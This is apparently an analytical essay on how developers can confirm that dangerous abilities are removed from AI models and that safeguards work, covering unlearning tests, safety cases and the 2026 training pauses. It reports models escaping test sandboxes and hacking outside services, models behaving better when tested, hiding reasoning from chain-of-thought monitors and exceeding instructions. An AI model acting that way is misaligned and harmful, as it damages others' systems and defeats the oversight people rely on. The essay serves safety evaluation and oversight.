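A filtered model may therefore still have the ability if the user can supply the knowledge that is missing from its weights. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right text with a search tool could also read it without the model. The danger is greater if the person can find the text but can't understand it.

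Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behavior. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of the training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic output than unfiltered ones. A model can produce rude text without the kind of precise facts it needs to explain a laboratory method.

### Comparison with a model that never saw the material

O'Brien and colleagues could tell what filtering had achieved because they had also trained a model of the same design on unfiltered data. For a model that has undergone unlearning, the equivalent comparison is with a reference model trained from scratch on the same data minus the hazardous documents.

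Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only when the aim is to match such a reference. In their terms, WMDP measures suppression, because it shows only whether scores have gone down. They would compare the two models' full patterns of answers and retrain both to see whether hidden knowledge comes back in one but not the other.

They also want tests of derived abilities, which are skills that a model gained from the deleted material but that go beyond it. Suppose a developer trained a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and must now remove their influence. The model may still be better at mathematics because of those solutions even if it can no longer reproduce them, so testers should give it new problems and see whether it does better than the reference. Similarly, a model might fail every question from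 deleted papers on hazardous biology and still plan experiments better because it was trained on them.

Comparing the model with a reference supports the strongest claim about the data, that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on them. This may not show that the model is safe, because the reference may have learned the same ability from other documents, as in the Spiderman example. Yoon and colleagues accept this, since their definition concerns the influence of particular data. A developer worried about weapons also has to check that the reference itself is harmless. The reliability of the comparison depends on the quality of the list of deleted documents, as the damage count in Iraq depended on the quality of the list of weapons sites.

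The main practical difficulty is that the reference model usually doesn't exist. Qiu and colleagues say that full retraining is generally infeasible for large models and that outside auditors can't see the data they would need. Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as a smaller pair of models or a version saved before training on the hazardous material, as long as the developer explains what the substitute can't show.

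*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tried to avoid needing a reference model at test time. Its experiments added known facts to models, so that true reference models could be trained and each test checked against them. A test with fixed pass marks accepted the true reference in only 1 of 45 cases, so it would have led to a needless repeat nearly every time. A second test, which ranked each model's answers relative to those of a base model, accepted the reference in 44 of 45 cases and rejected every model that openly retained the facts. However, it caught only 35 of 45 cases of one kind of suppression, and would have falsely confirmed removal in the other 10.

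### Retraining effort as a recovery time

US military analysts estimate how long a damaged target will take to recover, and the effort needed to retrain a model gives a comparable figure. By this measure, most unlearning barely delays recovery, while filtering delays it by at least 17 hours, the time each of O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took on two graphics processors. A recovery time is more useful than a pass or fail because evaluators can compare it with a likely attacker's resources.

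Seventeen hours isn't long, and O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone who can run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the real obstacle is finding good training material. The WMDP questions and texts reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to get. Nobody yet knows how closely the effort of collecting it corresponds to the harm it could do.

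Removing a capability from a model differs from bombing radar sites in other ways too. An army has to repair each site separately, but once one person has retrained a model, everyone else can copy it immediately, so the recovery time that matters is the fastest attacker's. An air force can also bomb a repaired site again, whereas a developer can't recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

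A long recovery also means something different for a model than for an enemy's power grid. Analysts don't much care whether the enemy repairs a generator or buys a new one, as long as the power stays off. With a model, enough training will teach a subject even to a network that was never trained on it, so the number of steps can't show by itself whether the old knowledge was hidden or gone. Deeb and Roger criticize relearning time as a test for this reason. *DETER* supplies a benchmark by measuring how much retraining a model needs to catch up with one trained on unfiltered data, but judging whether recovery was suspiciously quick requires a figure for a model that never saw the material.

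Finally, the measured effort is only what the testers needed. A more skillful attacker may need less, so developers should treat the figure as an upper limit on their protection.

### Whether one passed benchmark can confirm removal

In Che and colleagues' experiments, the best version from each of the eight methods scored between 24 and 32 percent on WMDP biology, but seven of the eight then returned to between 57 and 71 percent. A low score was therefore almost useless for determining whether a method had removed the capability or only suppressed it.

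The earlier pump calculation shows how little such a pass should change anyone's mind. Suppose eight in ten attempted removals only suppress the ability, and every real removal passes. These figures are invented, apart from the last row, which uses the pass rates from the relative test in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*:

| Test passed | Share of suppressed models that pass | Chance that the ability remains after a pass |
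|---|---|---|
| Direct question set | 95% | 79% |
| Retraining test | 10% | 29% |
| Relative test without a reference | 22% | 48% |

A pass on the question set lowers the chance that the ability remains only from 80 percent to 79. A second set of the same kind would add about as little, because a model whose ability is merely suppressed can pass both. A pass on the retraining test lowers the chance far more, to 29 percent, but that is still much too high for a dangerous ability. To lower it further, a developer needs either a better removal method or another test that catches what the retraining test misses.

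A pass on WMDP alone should therefore never count as confirmation of removal. It can support only the narrower claim that the model doesn't answer these questions when asked directly. A clear failure is more useful, provided testers have ruled out shortcuts such as choosing the longest answer. Finding a failure also costs little, so it makes sense to start with WMDP and spend money on retraining only the models that pass.

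Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards Reliable Forgetting* that a model can pass one test of unlearning and fail another, and that companies could report only the passes. The remedy, as with the drug makers' retests, is to name the tests and pass marks in advance and report every result.

### Fitting the tests into a release schedule

A rule that accepted only WMDP would almost never force a re-check, because WMDP always returns a score, but it could confirm removal when the capability remained. A rule that accepted only a retrained reference would leave removal unconfirmed for most large models, because the computing for one large training run costs up to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Diamant and colleagues. Repeating the cheaper tests would not satisfy this rule.

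Retraining tests are a reasonable compromise. If one attempt takes 17 hours, trying 20 settings takes about two weeks in sequence, or 17 hours at once on 20 times as many processors. A leading commercial model is much larger than the ones in these experiments, so its tests would need more computation, but still far less than training it again. A developer who filters the data can also train two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, while preparing the main run. The results may not carry over exactly to the larger model, but they would be available before its release.

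If unlearning has broken the model, its failure to relearn the dangerous ability in a retraining test doesn't show whether the ability was removed. The developer has to repair or replace the model before testing again. There is also a case for scheduling a retest whenever a developer trains the model further, because even harmless training can bring suppressed knowledge back.

### When suppression may be enough

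Hidden knowledge may matter less if a company keeps the weights on its own servers and only lets outsiders send prompts, because they then can't retrain the model. The company can also screen prompts and answers with separate classifiers. Deeb and Roger concede that removal may be a stricter standard than safety requires, and Yoon and colleagues agree that non-disclosure is often sufficient when the goal is only to control what a model says.

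Che and colleagues' tests give the argument some support. After representation rerouting, the best prompt attack raised the score only from 26 to 28 percent, while retraining raised it to 66 percent. For a closed model, the 28 percent is closer to what an outsider could achieve.

But the 28 percent comes from five kinds of prompt attack, and another kind might work better. Che and colleagues found that retraining matched or beat the best of those five on 64 of 65 models, and matched or beat the best secret attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of 65. A model that resists retraining is therefore likely to resist new prompts too. Failing the retraining test doesn't prove that a model's safeguards will fail behind a closed interface, but it is a reason to examine them more closely.

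Suppression also makes safety depend on conditions that can change. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, says that suppression's guarantees hold only against the kind of adversary the evaluators assumed. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, which gives outsiders a limited way to change the weights. Someone who stole the weights could do whatever the testers did, and could recover the ability within 16 steps for most of the unlearning methods in these experiments.

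## Confirming AI safeguards before release or resumed training

A company that relies on a safeguard already knows that its model still has the dangerous ability, so it would learn very little from retraining the model to bring the ability back. The company has to confirm that the safeguard stops whoever it is meant to stop, whether people or the model itself, and that the safeguard is switched on everywhere the model runs.

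Two companies had trouble with coverage in the summer of 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of a controlled test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reported three incidents of its own models getting into real computer systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that those models were running without their cyber safeguards so that testers could measure what they could do.

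In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI writes that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that OpenAI's tests have adequate safeguards, and the attack came from a test. Similarly, Knight Capital's new code worked on the seven servers that had it, but the company's losses came from an eighth server that didn't.

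### What a safety case contains

Engineers in some dangerous industries present this kind of evidence in a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" means that the risk is not unacceptable, so somebody still has to choose a threshold for unacceptable risk.

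Suppose a developer wants to continue training a model that is good at breaking into computers. Its main claim is that the training run won't damage anyone else's systems. It supports this with three smaller claims, and the figures here are invented:

| Claim | Evidence | Chance that the claim is wrong in a given run |
|---|---|---|
| The model won't try to leave its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in | Tests that tempt it to leave | 1% |
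| If it tries, the sandbox will hold | Deliberate attempts to break out | 5% |
| If it gets out, a monitor will stop it in time | Replays of past incidents | 10% |

If the three failures are independent, the chance of damage is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 1 in 20,000. No single piece of evidence comes close to supporting that figure. By the rule of three, tests of the model's behavior alone would need about 60,000 clean results to support it.

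### One assumption under three claims

Now suppose the model can tell when it is being tested and behaves better during tests. Its real chance of trying to leave might be 50 percent instead of 1 percent. Suppose also that the monitor works by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, and that the model leaves out its real intentions. The monitor then misses every attempt. The chance of damage rises to 0.50 × 0.05, or 1 in 40, which is 500 times the original estimate.

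Confidence in the sandbox may also depend on the assumption that the model hides nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their models try to break out of sandboxes to find weaknesses, and a model that held back would make the sandbox look stronger than it is. All three claims would then share that assumption, and a reviewer would be wrong to count them as independent lines of evidence.

In its safety report on Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities, OpenAI says that models of this class could evade monitors of their reasoning in adversarial tests, though mostly in tests where the company had instructed them to. Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* (2026) relays an Axios report that some unreleased models have shown signs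 of concealing their reasoning. That claim is hard to weigh because Axios's sources are employees who have seen evidence that outsiders haven't.

Developers can also damage this evidence by accident. If a program that scores a model during training has access to the model's reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a good score. Both companies have accidentally given scoring programs this access in some training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood, an AI safety organization, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

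The assumption seems tolerable for now, but a safety case should include at least one barrier that would hold if it were false. A network with no route to the internet is a good candidate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that companies should train their most advanced models without live internet access, but warns against relying on sandboxes alone.

### What the companies stopped, and what let them resume

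Most of the 2026 pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues such a run on a frontier model. By then, OpenAI's summer pause was largely over. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and its guidelines don't cover the use of finished models, inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The pauses therefore ended under less formal rules, shown in the table.

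| What stopped | What had to be in place before it resumed | Who judged | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April: changes to its training environments | A new certification for every repaired environment | Anthropic; reviewers not disclosed | About a month |
| OpenAI, July: frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet tools | New security controls, checked for each workload | OpenAI; deciders not disclosed | Varied; many workloads still paused on August 18 |
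| OpenAI, summer: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Hardened and attacked research systems, wider monitoring | OpenAI; deciders not disclosed | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements, more evidence of alignment; pass marks not disclosed | OpenAI; deciders not disclosed | Ended August 28; start date not disclosed |
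| Anthropic, summer: cyber tests of unreleased models by outside organizations | New practices for the testers, such as sealed sandboxes and live monitoring | Anthropic; deciders not disclosed | Over by August 31; exact length not disclosed |
| Anthropic, summer: higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | A classifier to detect escape attempts; manual review for some | Anthropic; deciders not disclosed | Several weeks; some still paused on August 31 |
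| OpenAI, September: training of its most capable models | No internet access, break-out attempts by AI agents, repairs to the flaws they found | OpenAI; outside approval not disclosed | 11 days, ending October 1 |

OpenAI paused training in September after a research model got limited internet access through a configuration error. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, says the pause lasted 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the company resumed training on October 1 and disclosed this on October 23. Outsiders therefore had no chance to question the decision until about three weeks after training restarted.

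These figures don't show how long confirmation took, because neither company separates building time from testing time. As with the 737 MAX, most of the time probably went to building the safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes substantial engineering work and great cost and delay to the company's research.

None of the accounts describes a company repeating a test because its rule rejected the result. The companies mostly accepted evidence from their own staff and systems, which they could produce whenever they wanted. Relying on this evidence avoids the fog that the inspectorate faced, but it doesn't prevent a false confirmation if the staff are mistaken or in a hurry.

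Anthropic's review of training environments is the closest example of a bottleneck created by requiring confirmation from a designated source. Automated tools flagged suspect environments, and a human had to decide each case. By the spring of 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could review them, so it froze changes and rebuilt the process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Human reviewers also wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training for longer.

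If OpenAI's monitoring suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff receive an alert and have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is sensible because missing a real breach is probably far worse than pausing a healthy run, and half an hour of inconclusive searching would rarely make a breach unlikely enough to ignore.

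The rule may still be too slow. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble, so an hour could pass before anyone stops the model, and a fast agent can do a lot in that time. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but someone must first decide to give that order. Anthropic's classifier for test environments blocks a suspicious action before it happens and then alerts a human. This is safer, but false alarms interrupt more work.

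### When a clean result means something

OpenAI tested Astra with the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It planted tempting targets nearby to see whether the model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56 percent of tests, but Astra never did.

Sol's result makes Astra's more convincing because it shows that the test can catch a model that misbehaves. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests, so outsiders can't calculate an upper limit on Astra's failure rate. Sol's result also doesn't rule out the possibility that a more capable model is better at recognizing a trap.

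Anthropic checked its own simulations by deliberately training a model on 80 environments that models had cheated in, or could have. That model tried to break out of simulated sandboxes and attack simulated companies. Anthropic then ran the same cyber simulations on several of its public models and found no misbehavior as serious. This is good evidence that those models don't have the fault Anthropic created. It is weaker evidence about faults with other causes, and Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause.

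Replaying old incidents is a third way to test a safeguard. Before redeploying a long-running model internally, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitor. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be low severity. A replay can fail to detect variants of the old misbehavior, just as a test for the original SharePoint flaw can miss a variant of that flaw.

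Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for Sol. These rates cover single requests on a chosen list, so they don't measure how likely the model is to stop a determined person. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers and closer checks on risky accounts. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026) describes a November paper in which Anthropic similarly criticizes refusal rates and argues that testers should follow whole conversations.

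### Who can say no

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the framework requires adequate safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI placed Astra at that level for cybersecurity and declared its safeguards sufficient in the same announcement.

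In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the new training guidelines call for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would add the board and ordinary technical staff so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. He doubts that the full list would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, though he thinks it is far better than current practice.

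Self-assessment can stop a release. In September OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. Because the decision was expensive and public, it is better evidence of an honest process than passing results would be. But the company plans further training on the same base model, and repeated attempts raise the problem of testing until something passes again. Outsiders therefore need to know how many candidates failed before the company released one.

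Outside testers have less to gain from a passing result, and they find problems that insiders miss. In a 2026 pilot review, Redwood and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said in October that they had not verified the fixes. People outside OpenAI therefore have a record of the patches but no test showing that they work.

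Reviewers' access varies a good deal. The pilot review examined internal systems, whereas Redwood's review of the training accident mostly assessed OpenAI's own analysis. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic credits the US and British governments' testers with materially improving the security of its systems. Anthropic had also arranged for METR to review its July incidents, but ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026) reports that this review was still being planned when outside testing resumed. METR's findings therefore could not have been a condition of restarting.

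The British testers work for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In its published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, AISI asks developers to state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan further checks after release, and justify the conclusion. This order helps because a developer that states its requirement first can't easily lower it to fit the results. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI warns that progress has outpaced several oversight practices, with risks now appearing during development. It also says it isn't seeking to impose requirements, so a developer can release a model despite AISI's objections.

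Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, which should help with access. To confirm that a safeguard works, the evaluators would also need the results of failed tests, permission to attack the safeguard, and time to test the repairs.

Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has passed laws on independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors. An auditor could check only that a company followed its written procedure, or could test whether the safeguard works, which would be much stronger evidence. The recommendations that California's governor released in November call for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, under standards set by the state, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would also let the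 state order an emergency shutdown, a power that outside testers now lack.

### How long testing should take

Suppose a safeguard has one serious weakness, and a team of testers has a 5 percent chance of finding it on any given day. In five days they would miss it 77 percent of the time. In 25 days they would still miss it 28 percent of the time, and they would need 59 days to bring the chance of missing it below 5 percent. A clean report from a five-day test is therefore little evidence that the safeguard has no serious weakness, even if the testers are skilled.

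The testing window also has to leave time to fix weaknesses and check the fixes. If testers find a weakness at the end of the window, the company can fix it before launch, but nobody will have time to check the fix. A second round of testing would roughly double the time needed, unless the company limited it to the parts that changed.

On August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra might be at the Critical level. It announced that the model's safeguards were sufficient 25 days later, on September 1. It had begun strengthening some of them before August 7, and it was still testing them on the day of the announcement, with a new wave of attacks under way and a round-the-clock team to handle any problems they exposed. Neither company's announcement gives the number of days outside testers had.

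The case for a shorter window is strongest when the model can protect people. During one of OpenAI's evaluations, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and the company began reporting them to the maintainers. In September, while its agents were testing their own sandboxes, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a common data compression tool, that attackers could have used to run code on other people's systems. If defenders have to wait two more months for such a model, some flaws will stay open that much longer, and criminals may find them first.

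Safeguards also have continuing drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, and warns that its checks may interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. A company that pauses for testing may also fall behind competitors that don't. Anthropic wants a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down, which would make long testing periods easier to accept.

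Keeping a model private makes some of the evidence harder to get. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, complains that Anthropic prevented experts from checking its claims by withholding a model from even a limited release for independent evaluation. She objects to secrecy more than to delay, and a company can meet this objection by giving outside testers the model before customers get it.

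Most of the protective benefit doesn't require a full release either. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and to other defenders later, while ordinary users got a more restricted version. Defenders can then start repairing software while testing continues, as long as the small group's access is well guarded. More staff can also shorten testing. Four teams searching independently would need about 15 days for work that takes one team 59, though they would save much less time if they all tried the same ideas.
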